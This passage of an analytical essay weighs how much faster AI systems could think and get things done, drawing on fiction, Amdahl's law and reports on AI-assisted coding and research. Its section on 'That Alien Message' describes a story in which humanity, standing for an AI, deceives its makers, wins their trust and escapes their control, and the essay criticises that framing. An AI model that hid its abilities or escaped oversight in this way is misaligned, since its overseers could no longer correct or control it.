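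He also made the overtaking easy to believe by speeding up everything the cheela touch. They build their own instruments and do their own experiments at nuclear speed, and humans are the only things they have to wait for. An AI on Earth would have to wait for much more. *Dragon's Egg* is a good guide to what a fast civilisation could do in a fast world, but that is not quite the situation that worries readers about AI.

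### Many speeds at once

All these stories have just two speeds of thought, theirs and ours. The economist Robin Hanson dropped this assumption in *The Age of Em* (2016). The book reads at times like science fiction, but he meant it as a forecast. He supposed that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software before anyone works out how to build an AI from scratch. He called the emulated people ems and used standard economics and social science to guess how they would live.

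A typical em in the book runs about a thousand times faster than a human. Faster ems cost more to run because, over a wide range of speeds, doubling an em's speed takes about twice as much hardware, so ems choose a speed to suit their work and income. Managers run faster than the people they manage, which gives them time for more meetings. Retired ems can live cheaply at a low speed while the working world moves much faster around them.

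Hanson followed the consequences further than most novelists would. A small limb can swing back and forth faster than a large one, so an em with a fast mind would want a small body. If it thought a thousand times faster than a human, a body in proportion would be less than two millimetres tall. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, which feels like a full second to a typical em, so ems who want to chat without long pauses have to live close together.

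Robin Hanson thought the economy of ems (emulated human minds) might double in size every month or so. To a human this growth would look explosive, but a typical em would experience that month as more than eighty years and might find the world rather settled. He also guessed that the whole era might last only a year or two by the clock, which ems would experience as one or two thousand years.

Most of the book's details about managers and retirement depend on its first assumption, that engineers will emulate a brain before they build any other kind of AI. But its prediction that minds will run at many different speeds seems likely to hold even if the rest of the forecast doesn't, because it requires only that faster thinking costs more and that not everyone wants to pay for it.

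### People as plants

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch recommended using a slow-motion film of a railway platform, rather than a story, to explain the danger of AI. He had spent about twelve years trying to persuade people that AI could wipe out humanity, and they often asked him how it might happen. When he described a scenario, they thought of a way to prevent that scenario and stopped worrying. So he began to talk about speed. He showed people the film and asked them to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decided and acted ten million times faster than humans. He suggested that humans would be to those systems what plants are to us.

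Critch tried the comparison on about thirty people and showed the film to about half of them. All of them seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and those who had seen the film seemed to spend considerably more time thinking up their own ideas about what could go wrong. This evidence is interesting but weak, because Critch picked the people, made the argument and judged the results himself, and people who have just watched a film at someone's request may feel obliged to say something about it. Researchers have since run proper experiments on how such material affects audiences.

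The film was part of *Stainless*, a series by the photographer Adam Magyar, who pointed a high-speed camera at the platform from an arriving train. Critch said it was slowed down a hundred times. A commenter doubted this, because the two-minute clip would then cover only 1.2 seconds, and a train can't stop that quickly. He divided Magyar's 1,300 frames a second by the 50 frames a second listed for the video and got a factor of 26.

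The commenter was right that a slowdown factor of 100 is too high, but 26 is probably too low. PetaPixel's *Stainless* (2014) reports Magyar's own figure of 56. PRI (2015) compares his 1,300 frames a second with the 24 of ordinary cinema, which gives 54. The best check comes from Nautilus' *A Photographer Who Tinkers With Time* (2014), which reports that the full version lasts almost eleven minutes and shows about a dozen seconds of real time, a factor of about 55. The clip may not cover the train's whole stop.

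Even at the right speed, the film falls far short of a ten-million-fold slowdown. At that rate, the dozen seconds on the platform would take nearly four years to watch. Two minutes of film would cover twelve millionths of a second, in which a person running for a train moves about the width of a hair, so a photograph would be more accurate. The film also exaggerates how still people are, because passengers waiting for a train mostly stand about at any speed. Nautilus mentions two girls who run across the platform in the Berlin version, and another commenter preferred a clip with a running girl because without her it was hard to tell that the film was moving at all.

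The comparison with plants is better than the film. At Critch's factor of ten million, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second would seem to advance about twelve millimetres in a subjective day. A lawn in good weather grows a few millimetres a day, so a pedestrian would move at about the speed of a vigorous plant, at least to something that only watched. Critch asked his listeners to imagine AI systems that also *act* ten million times faster. That is a much larger assumption, and several of his readers objected to it.

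He preferred to describe the gap in terms of speed rather than use the more common comparison, in which humans are to AI as gorillas or ants are to humans. He thought that comparison relied on too many assumptions about how the machine's mind would work, while an advantage in speed would hold for many different designs. That seems right if the advantage is anywhere near as large as he said.

### Where ten million comes from

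The figure comes from dividing the switching rate of a transistor by the firing rate of a neuron. The transistors in a modern processor switch about a billion times a second (1 gigahertz), and a busy neuron fires about a hundred times a second (100 hertz), so the transistors are about ten million times faster.

The ratio depends a good deal on which neuron one chooses. A neuron can fire at most about a thousand times a second, which brings the ratio down to a million, the figure Bostrom gave for an artificial neuron. Many neurons fire only about once a second, which would make the ratio a billion. Nobody seems to use that figure, perhaps because it sounds silly, but it is as justified as the others.

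A more serious problem is that neither a tick of a processor nor the firing of a neuron is a thought. A thought takes many steps, one after another, and the number of steps matters as much as their rate. If a machine takes f steps a second and needs n of them in a row for a certain thought, it can have that thought f/n times a second. The speed-up factor is therefore

(f of machine ÷ f of brain) × (n of brain ÷ n of machine)

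The first bracket is the famous ten million. Using it as a ratio of thinking speeds assumes that the second bracket equals one, meaning that a machine needs exactly as many steps as a brain.

A one-gigahertz processor ticks ten million times faster than a neuron firing at 100 hertz, but there is no reason to expect it to think ten million times faster. A person recognises a face in about a fifth of a second, which allows only about twenty firings in a row. That is enough because billions of neurons work at once. If the processor needed 20,000 ticks in a row for the same job, it would be 10,000 times faster than the person, and if it needed 200 million, it would be no faster.

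In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the AI researcher Ege Erdil compares a chip's clock speed with the speed of an AI running on it. The A100, a chip widely used for AI, ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from its nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. The basic operation in a language model is multiplying large grids of numbers. The quickest multiplication takes 4.5 millionths of a second, or more than 6,000 ticks, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 millionths. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, a typical large model does about 200 of these in a row, each starting only after the one before has finished. A token therefore takes about a fiftieth of a second, or 28 million ticks. These figures are for the hardware of the time, but the same reasoning applies to any chip.

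Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) explains that neurons communicate by varying the pattern, strength and frequency of their signals, as well as by firing or not firing, and that they use different chemicals for different messages. One firing may therefore accomplish as much as many clock ticks, though nobody knows how many.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares supposed that a machine might need a thousand operations to do the work of one neural spike, and concluded that it could still think 10,000 times faster than a human. Some critics replied that a thousand was far too few. Their defenders answered that the critics were counting every operation, when only those that must happen in sequence slow a machine down, and the rest can run in parallel on more hardware. The defenders have the stronger argument about what is possible, but it makes the speed-up depend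 on how much hardware someone is willing to buy, which the simple ratio leaves out.

A hardware engineer who replied to Erdil estimated that a language model of the time could run about a million times faster than a brain if every connection in it had its own circuit, but that this would take some 310,000 times as much silicon as a single chip contains. Erdil doubted that signals could cross such a large machine quickly enough. The engineer thought that splitting it into many linked chips would help, but they did not resolve the disagreement.

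Erdil preferred to compare the total amount of arithmetic. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as one of the best AI chips of early 2024. Two reasonable-sounding comparisons of a chip with a brain therefore give very different ratios, ten million to one and about one to one. Total arithmetic doesn't measure thinking speed either, because ten minds working side by side do as much arithmetic as one mind working ten times as fast. It may be a fair measure of a collective superintelligence, but the stories about frozen crowds are about speed.

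Chess is a real case where the ratio of switching rates was badly misleading. A home computer's processor in 1997 switched about two million times faster than a neuron. But one participant in the discussion of Erdil's post remarked that chess programs on such machines could match the top human players only with vastly more time to think.

### A person, only faster

The frozen world also misleads readers about the kind of mind watching it. Gibberne and his friend are the same men at a thousand times the speed, and they use it to make faces and throw a dog. Vinge would have called this weak superhumanity. One of Critch's readers complained that the slow-motion film would encourage people to picture an AI as a sped-up human, when the greater danger might be that it understood the world in quite different terms. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, was more careful about the distinction.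 In *LLMs can be faster* he recommended watching language models on special chips that produce text almost instantly, because they help people imagine an intelligence that is "super-fast" rather than "super-smart".

A real machine is also unlikely to be faster than people by the same factor at every task. In the exchange under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a participant estimated that a language model wrote about twenty times as fast as a quick typist, while computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do. No row of the table describes a machine whose speed advantage varies by task.

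Finally, these stories assume that the fast mind has to experience the wait. Wells's narrator has half an hour to inspect the crowd because he can't pause his mind, and a cheela who asks the humans a question grows old before the conversation makes much progress. A program can stop running until the reply arrives. If it experiences time at all, the human would seem to answer at once, and the teacup would seem to hit the floor as soon as it was dropped.

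## How much does faster thinking speed up what gets done?

The main objection to stories about fast minds is that thinking faster doesn't speed up the things a mind has to wait for. Bacteria divide at their own rate, and a committee that meets on Thursdays won't meet earlier just because one member has finished thinking. A program can avoid the boredom of waiting by pausing until someone answers, but the answer doesn't come any sooner. A mind that thinks a million times faster than a human may therefore get things done only a few times faster, depending on how much of the work is thinking.

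### The part that stays slow

Computer engineers worked out the arithmetic long ago. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who had designed mainframe computers at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that they can share, while the rest takes as long as before. Engineers now write Amdahl's law as

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets.

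A ten-year research project might consist of eight years of thinking and two years of laboratory work, so that p is 0.8. If the researchers think ten times faster, the thinking takes less than ten months and the project takes 2.8 years. If they think a million times faster, the thinking takes about four minutes and the project takes just over two years. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times faster, because the laboratory work still takes two years.

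The overall speed-up for other projects looks like this:

| Share of the project that stays slow | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 1 million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the top two rows, it hardly matters whether the mind is a hundred or a million times faster. The slow share matters much more, though stories about fast minds rarely mention it, and it varies widely between fields. A mathematician needs almost no laboratory time, whereas clinical trials take up more than half of the roughly ten years it usually takes to develop a drug. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its Claude models to develop new ones, gives examples of waits that no amount of intelligence would shorten, such as the decades of use needed to learn a drug's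 long-term effects and the time until a constitution allows an election.

### Energy and light

Wells got round the problem by speeding up his characters' bodies along with their minds, but this takes a great deal of energy. Kinetic energy is ½mv², so moving the same body 100 times faster takes 10,000 times the energy. The movement also takes a hundredth of the time, so a motor would need a million times the power. A one-kilogram robot hand moving at one metre a second has half a joule of kinetic energy. At 100 metres a second it has 5,000 joules, more than a typical rifle bullet, and it has to stop without breaking anything. Gibberne and his friend, who only scorch their trousers when they jog along the clifftop at two or three miles a second, would each have had roughly the energy of 130 kilograms of TNT.

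An AI that took over today's factories and drones couldn't make them act ten million times faster, the speedup assumed in Critch's argument, because their motors and bearings are built for ordinary speeds. It might still get more out of them by managing them better, never leaving a machine idle or making a careless mistake.

The speed of light sets another limit. At a speed-up factor of a million, light covers only about 300 metres in a subjective second, so a mind split between opposite ends of a large data centre would already notice the delay. A message to the far side of the Earth would take at least 18 subjective hours, and the reply would take just as long. A worldwide mind running at that speed would have to let its distant parts act on their own between messages, as old empires did with their provincial governors.

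Both limits are firm, but they matter most at extreme speeds. At 100 times human speed, the same message would take about seven subjective seconds to cross the world, which is irritating but workable. Physics therefore gives little reason to doubt the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei expects.

### Ways round the bottleneck

Amdahl's law applies when the fast thinker does the same work as the slow one, but a clever mind would presumably look for a way to do less of the work that faster thinking doesn't speed up.

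A faster mind might need fewer experiments, because it would have subjective years between results to work out what each one implied and choose the next test carefully. *That Alien Message* relies on this idea more than any of the other stories. Real systems give it only modest support. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude, had pursued an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, judged that Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, had beaten the human's choice 64 per cent of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the human's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Models like these can be useful for avoiding some wasted experiments, but they are a long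 way from making experiments unnecessary.

It could also run many experiments at once. In another Anthropic project, a team of Claude agents (AI programs that carry out tasks using software tools) studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Running experiments side by side helps only when they don't depend on each other's results. It also can't shorten a single long experiment. A drug study that has to follow patients for ten years will still take ten years with ten times as many patients, although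 its results will be more precise.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Engineers simulate many car crashes before they crash a real car, because they know the relevant physics well and have enough computing power. But a simulation also takes clock time to run, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. And where scientists don't know the laws or the starting conditions, a simulation can only work out the consequences of their guesses.

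The strongest reply, at least in the long run, is that a fast mind could build faster tools. The first human genome took thirteen years to sequence, and a laboratory can now sequence one in about a day. In software, a new tool can be ready in seconds. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the original code was, so nobody should expect real training to become 52 times faster. A new kind of microscope is harder to speed up, because somebody has to build the first one with the old, slow tools.

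Parallel work and faster software already have support in practice, as does simulation in fields where the science is well understood. The claim that a better thinker could manage with far fewer experiments has the least support, though it would help most where experiments take years. Some stories need none of these. Forward gave the cheela fast tools from the start, and Vinge's prisoner needs only conversation, though he has to wait for his jailers. *AI 2027* is unusually careful about bottlenecks. It describes 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. They make progress in AI algorithms only four times faster, and that figure is a guess.

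### How fast are real AI systems?

The language models of 2025 and 2026 are much slower than the minds in most of these stories. Erdil's figure of a fiftieth of a second per token comes to about 2,250 words a minute, if a token is three-quarters of a word. People read roughly 240 words a minute and speak about 150, so the model writes about nine times as fast as a person reads and fifteen times as fast as a person talks. OpenAI says that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small programming model it released in February 2026, produces more than 1,000 tokens a second on special hardware. That is nearly 190 times reading speed and 300 times speaking speed, but a millionfold speedup would still be thousands of times faster. Writing speed also differs from thinking speed, since a model may write pages of working to reach a conclusion that a person sees at a glance.

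A better test is a large job from start to finish. In 2026 Jarred Sumner, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he split the work among four groups of 16 Claudes, which translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Each batch of changes also went through two AI reviews meant to find faults. At that point none of the new code compiled, meaning that the computer couldn't turn it into a working program, and Claude spent about twelve more hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

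*The Rustification of Bun* reports that the port to Rust took 11 days and about 50 workflows (scripted sequences of tasks for agents). It cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and produced over a million lines of Rust. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand. If he was right, the port was about 33 times faster in calendar time.

At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. If all 64 Claudes were working at the time, each was writing about 20 lines a minute, not much faster than a very quick typist who already knew what to type. Most of the gain came from running so many of them at once and from working through the night. At the peak rate, a million lines would have taken about 13 hours, but the port took twenty times as long because writing the code was only part of the job.

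Sumner says he spent most of those 11 days monitoring the workflows, reading the output for problems and getting Claude to change the process when he found any (quoted in Willison, 2026). He already had a set of tests with a million checks, which worked whatever language Bun was written in. Few jobs suit an AI so well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and a computer could check most of the work without waiting for a person, whereas no comparable set of tests exists for a new theory of ageing.

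AI companies now run many more agents. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and that none of the measured work is fully autonomous. OpenAI says its researchers also run several agents at once, and that its "automated research intern" can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

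Thirty thousand agents are not equivalent to thirty thousand busy employees, because agents are often idle. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic study in which agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, making such an agent infinitely fast would shorten its sessions by only about a fifth. Waiting matters less for an agent than for a person, since an idle agent costs little and its supervisor may be busy with five others. But supervisors have less time to spare, as setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring.

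### Where the work piles up

A large amount of new code is useful only if somebody can deal with it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double the engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it goes into the main code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

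The company reached its goal, but it took ten months. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests in total but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer left a comment fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent.

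The proportion of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise. Either human review had been catching fewer faults than everyone supposed, or the missed faults take longer to show up. He and colleagues warn that their measures leave out many defects and how hard the code will be to maintain, so it is too early to tell which explanation is right.

The objection from bottlenecks relies on Amdahl's law, which treats the slow part of a process as fixed, but in this case people shrank the slow part by reading less. They could not get around a physical limit, such as the speed of light, in the same way. Companies that let AI work without waiting for people may also outcompete those that don't, which gives the others a reason to follow. Human bottlenecks are therefore a weaker protection against fast machines than physical ones, and removing them also removes a chance to notice mistakes.

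The same thing may be happening elsewhere, though the evidence is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Humans kept reviewing about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, but the share fell below 30 per cent for "fleet operators", the contributors whose work showed the most automation. Humans had reviewed only about half of the fleet operators' work in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

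Even after review, much of the extra code never becomes a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, they estimated these increases:

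| What they counted | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases, the versions that developers package for users, rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with an economic model in which AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. At zero, the two would be like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes would be useless. In a simplified version with a single stage, where code and human effort count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

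output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and effort both start at one and effort stays there, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by 26 per cent.

People may also be a bottleneck as customers. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications had increased in most of the four online marketplaces they examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not increased in any. The new applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

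### Has research itself sped up?

Many of the scenario stories depend on AI companies using AI to improve AI, and releases of ordinary software are an imperfect guide to how that works out. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that human code review has become a new bottleneck, which it calls a signature of Amdahl's law. In March 2026 it asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much.

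Researchers who produce eight times as much code don't necessarily get eight times as much research done. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, calculated that the extra code should still make a researcher more than twice as productive, provided it is as good and as concise as the old code. Some of his colleagues disagree.

Anthropic did not think that AI had doubled its overall rate of progress. It estimated that doubling would take a productivity boost about ten times larger than it had observed, or around fortyfold if the staff had estimated their own boost correctly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making the staff five times faster would be enough. Under Amdahl's law, a modest difference in how much of research is labour can explain this eightfold gap. Doubling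 progress takes a fortyfold boost if the boost applies to about 51 per cent of the work, but only a fivefold boost if it applies to about 63 per cent.

Newer evidence suggests that Anthropic's pace of progress has since nearly doubled. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports the results of METR's study of the company from August to October 2026. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, rather than to faster growth in computing power.

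These figures may overstate the improvement, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The published report also omits most of the evidence METR considered most useful, which Anthropic removed to protect confidential information, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Even so, a factor of about two is the best available estimate of how much fast, numerous AI workers have sped up research at a leading company. In informal polls, some employees thought they were working up to twelve times faster. They may be exaggerating, or they may be right about the parts of the job they had in mind. A twelvefold speed-up of just over half the work would make the whole job 1.9 times faster.

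### One genius or many workers

Current AI systems look much more like a crowd of uneven workers than like a single, extremely fast genius. METR's measurements show how uneven they are. It times human programmers on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. One such task, according to Understanding AI, is speeding up a tool for testing financial trades, which takes a person about eight hours. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, its 50 per cent time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes, about a tenth as long.

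Later models manage much longer tasks, and Anthropic credits Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours. But a model that fails about half the time on tasks of that length, and doesn't reliably report which attempts failed, needs its results checked. Many instances working together can port Bun in 11 days because a million automated tests check the work, but when people have to do the checking, the models have to wait for them.

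Many agents together might one day amount to a collective superintelligence, but a research effort that moves about twice as fast falls far short of Bostrom's standard. That could change quickly. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work might soon play a larger part at Anthropic, and each step that people stop checking reduces the share of work that moves at human speed. For now, the closest match is probably Hanson's society of ems, although his managers ran faster than their workers and Anthropic's run slower.

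## What does "That Alien Message" argue, and is it right?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* is set on an Earth where gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140, and where one child in a thousand, rather than one in a million, could become an Einstein. One night some of the stars begin to change. About once a second, a single star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, and the changes appear synchronized only from Earth. People record each change as a bit, a one or a zero.

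They soon notice that each group of 32 bits is much like the one before. The second group differs from the first in only seven places. Two random groups would differ in about sixteen, and in seven or fewer only about once in a thousand tries. The message roughly repeats itself after 16,384 bits, which suggests a picture 512 groups wide, and it stops after 256 rows. One picture, or frame, therefore holds 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits and takes about 49 days to arrive at 1.005 seconds a bit.

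The world's scientists then have ten years to think about it. Their best theory is that the frame is a flat view of objects in five-dimensional space. Complicated theories can fit any data after the fact, so someone occasionally shows the first 32 rows to brilliant students who haven't seen the rest and checks how well their ideas predict the other 224. In the second frame, some of the objects have moved slightly. The third shows how their motion is changing, and the physicists have to revise their equations. The fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as the physicists expected.

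Thousands of years later, the frames show tentacled creatures trying to teach humanity the word "rock". Humanity concludes that the senders aren't very bright, and that its own universe is a simulation running on their computer. The humans in this story stand for an AI, and the slow aliens stand for the programmers who made it. Over half a billion years, humanity studies its makers, wins their trust and escapes their control without their noticing.

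Most stories about a machine in a box are told from the point of view of the people guarding it. In Yudkowsky's story, readers spend several pages hoping that humanity will solve a puzzle before they learn that humanity is in the box. By then it seems natural for humans to hide their intelligence, because their makers are powerful and careless and could switch off the world by accident. Nobody in the story argues for staying in the box. Readers who approve of the escape have accepted, without hearing an argument, that a machine in the same position would also want to escape. It might, but the story makes this easy to assume because its characters are human and readers expect humans to want to survive.

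### The prisoners' advantages

Humanity has speed, intelligence, numbers and patience, and the story never shows what would happen if it lacked one of them.

In the story, three alien days last half a billion human years, so the humans run about sixty billion times faster than the aliens. An alien second lasts about 1,900 human years. A million human years pass before the aliens explain how to reply to them, which is less than nine minutes in alien time. One frame every ten human years is about 190 frames per alien second, a rate that is fast but not unusual for a camera.

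The story's speedup is six thousand times larger than the ten million you get from comparing transistors with neurons, and even ten million is hard to defend as a speed of thought. If humanity thought only ten million times faster than the aliens, it would have less than fifteen hours for each frame from the same camera. At a hundred times faster, the top of the range Amodei expects, it would have about half a second.

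Yudkowsky's assumption that one person in a thousand would be a potential Einstein seems modest. On an ordinary bell curve, a person who is one in a million when the average IQ is 100 would be about one in fifty-five when the average is 140, though IQ scores mean little at these extremes. With today's population of about eight billion, one in a thousand would give the world eight million potential Einsteins. If only a million people worked on a frame for ten years, they would spend more than two person-years on each bit.

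Patience is the humans' strangest advantage. Most of humanity waits in frozen suspension while nine supergeniuses at a time look after the Earth. About a hundred million people take turns, so each would serve for about 45 years, which is a believable career. But no human institution has survived for more than a few thousand years, and the plan lasts a hundred thousand times longer than that without anyone losing interest or starting a war over it. Yudkowsky also had to stop his humans from building an AI to do the work, so the hardware melts whenever they try. Patience might be much easier to achieve with a real AI, since its makers can pause the program and restart it with its aims unchanged.

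### How much can one bit tell you?

Yudkowsky interrupts the story to give its moral, which is that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of what he saw. Some people had told Yudkowsky that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He agreed, but thought they had badly underestimated that limit.

The limit is that a new bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how probable they are. Suppose that the hypotheses predicting a one have a share q of the probability, and those predicting a zero have the rest. With probability q the bit is a one, which rules out a share of 1 − q. Otherwise it is a zero, which rules out q. The average share ruled out is therefore

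q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

which is never more than a half, and reaches a half only when q is a half. A surprising bit can rule out more, but nobody can count on being surprised.

If a billion hypotheses are equally likely, 30 yes-or-no observations can single out one of them, provided each rules out half of the hypotheses that remain. If each rules out only a quarter, it takes about 72. The game Twenty Questions works on the same principle, and its players know how hard it is to think of a question that splits the possibilities evenly.

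To describe the limit for an entire universe, Yudkowsky used Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation of the data by its simplicity. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed it in the 1960s. It works like this:

1. Take every possible computer program, written as a string of bits.
2. Give a program that is L bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so that every extra bit halves the weight.
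3. Run all the programs, and discard any whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Predict the next bit by adding up the weights of the surviving programs that predict a one, and comparing the total with that for a zero.

If the data so far are 01010101, one program that fits them prints 01 forever, and another prints 01 four times and then only zeros. If the extra instruction takes twenty bits, the second program has about a millionth of the weight of the first. The method therefore assigns a high probability, but not certainty, to the pattern continuing.

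Nobody can carry this out, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell whether a program that has stopped printing will ever print more. Yudkowsky added that the calculation, taken literally, would create every computable sentient being inside it, which "scarcely seems ethical", so he was glad it is only a formalism.

This is a generous upper limit. Four million independent bits could distinguish between 2⁴¹⁹⁴³⁰⁴ hypotheses, a number with more than 1.2 million digits. A program for the basic laws of physics would presumably be far shorter than four million bits, so a single picture would be more than enough to identify them if only the quantity of information mattered.

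But Yudkowsky mentioned two other limits that matter more for his argument. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A picture of an apple may contain millions of bits about the apple's colour and texture but almost none about gravity.

The limit also leaves out the work of finding the right hypothesis. A computer that tested a billion billion programs a second would need about 40,000 years to test all those that are 100 bits long, and every ten extra bits would multiply the time by about a thousand. A real mind has to guess well because it can't test every hypothesis. Yudkowsky was willing to bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will come remotely close to the limit. The mathematics shows that the limit is far above Einstein's level, but not how close a machine could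 get to it.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's boldest claim is that a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's 1915 theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky allowed that the superintelligence might still prefer Newton's older theory, in which masses attract each other, but said it would have Einstein's under "direct consideration". He added that it might even guess Einstein's theory from one frame, if the picture included a bent blade of grass.

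Three frames is a sensible number because one shows where the apple is, two show how fast it is moving, and three show whether its speed is changing. A webcam that takes 30 frames a second would see a dropped apple fall about 5 millimetres between the first two frames and 16 between the next two. If the picture is 512 pixels wide and shows a metre of the room, the difference of 11 millimetres covers more than five pixels, which is easy to see. At the story's 190 frames a second, the difference would be only about a quarter of a millimetre, so the first three frames from the aliens' faster camera would be less useful.

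In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim. He took it to mean that the machine would rate Newton's law highly after three frames of the apple, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Writing down the right equations wouldn't count, since random typing could produce them too.

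He first granted that the machine could work out how the file encodes a picture and would have no trouble with the mathematics. Two frames might also reveal that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. If it turns slightly, points near the middle of the red patch move further than points near the edge, while some markings vanish on one side and new ones appear on the other. Three frames would suggest acceleration. But after that each frame adds less, and it is hard to say what the twenty-first would add. Even a camera with 400 million pixels can't record information that doesn't reach its sensor.

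The difficulty begins when the machine tries to infer gravity from acceleration. Newton said that all masses attract each other, so two apples that fall side by side should drift together. On a webcam they show no sign of doing so, which would count as evidence against Newton's law to an observer who didn't know about the Earth. titotal imagined two 100-gram apples half a metre apart in empty space and calculated that their attraction would take five days to bring them together. He forgot to divide the force by the apple's mass, and the correct answer is a little over a day. In ten seconds each apple would move about a nanometre, or a millionth of a millimetre. A webcam still couldn't detect the attraction, because a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s, but he needed very heavy lead balls,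 a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts.

The machine could also choose simpler explanations, such as that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away. Even if the machine thought of this explanation, it couldn't tell whether the pull weakens with the square of the distance or with the cube, because in Newton's theory the pull at the bottom of a one-metre fall is only about three ten-millionths stronger than at the top.

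General relativity is much further out of reach. The size of its correction to Newton's theory at the Earth's surface is roughly

GM/(Rc²) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

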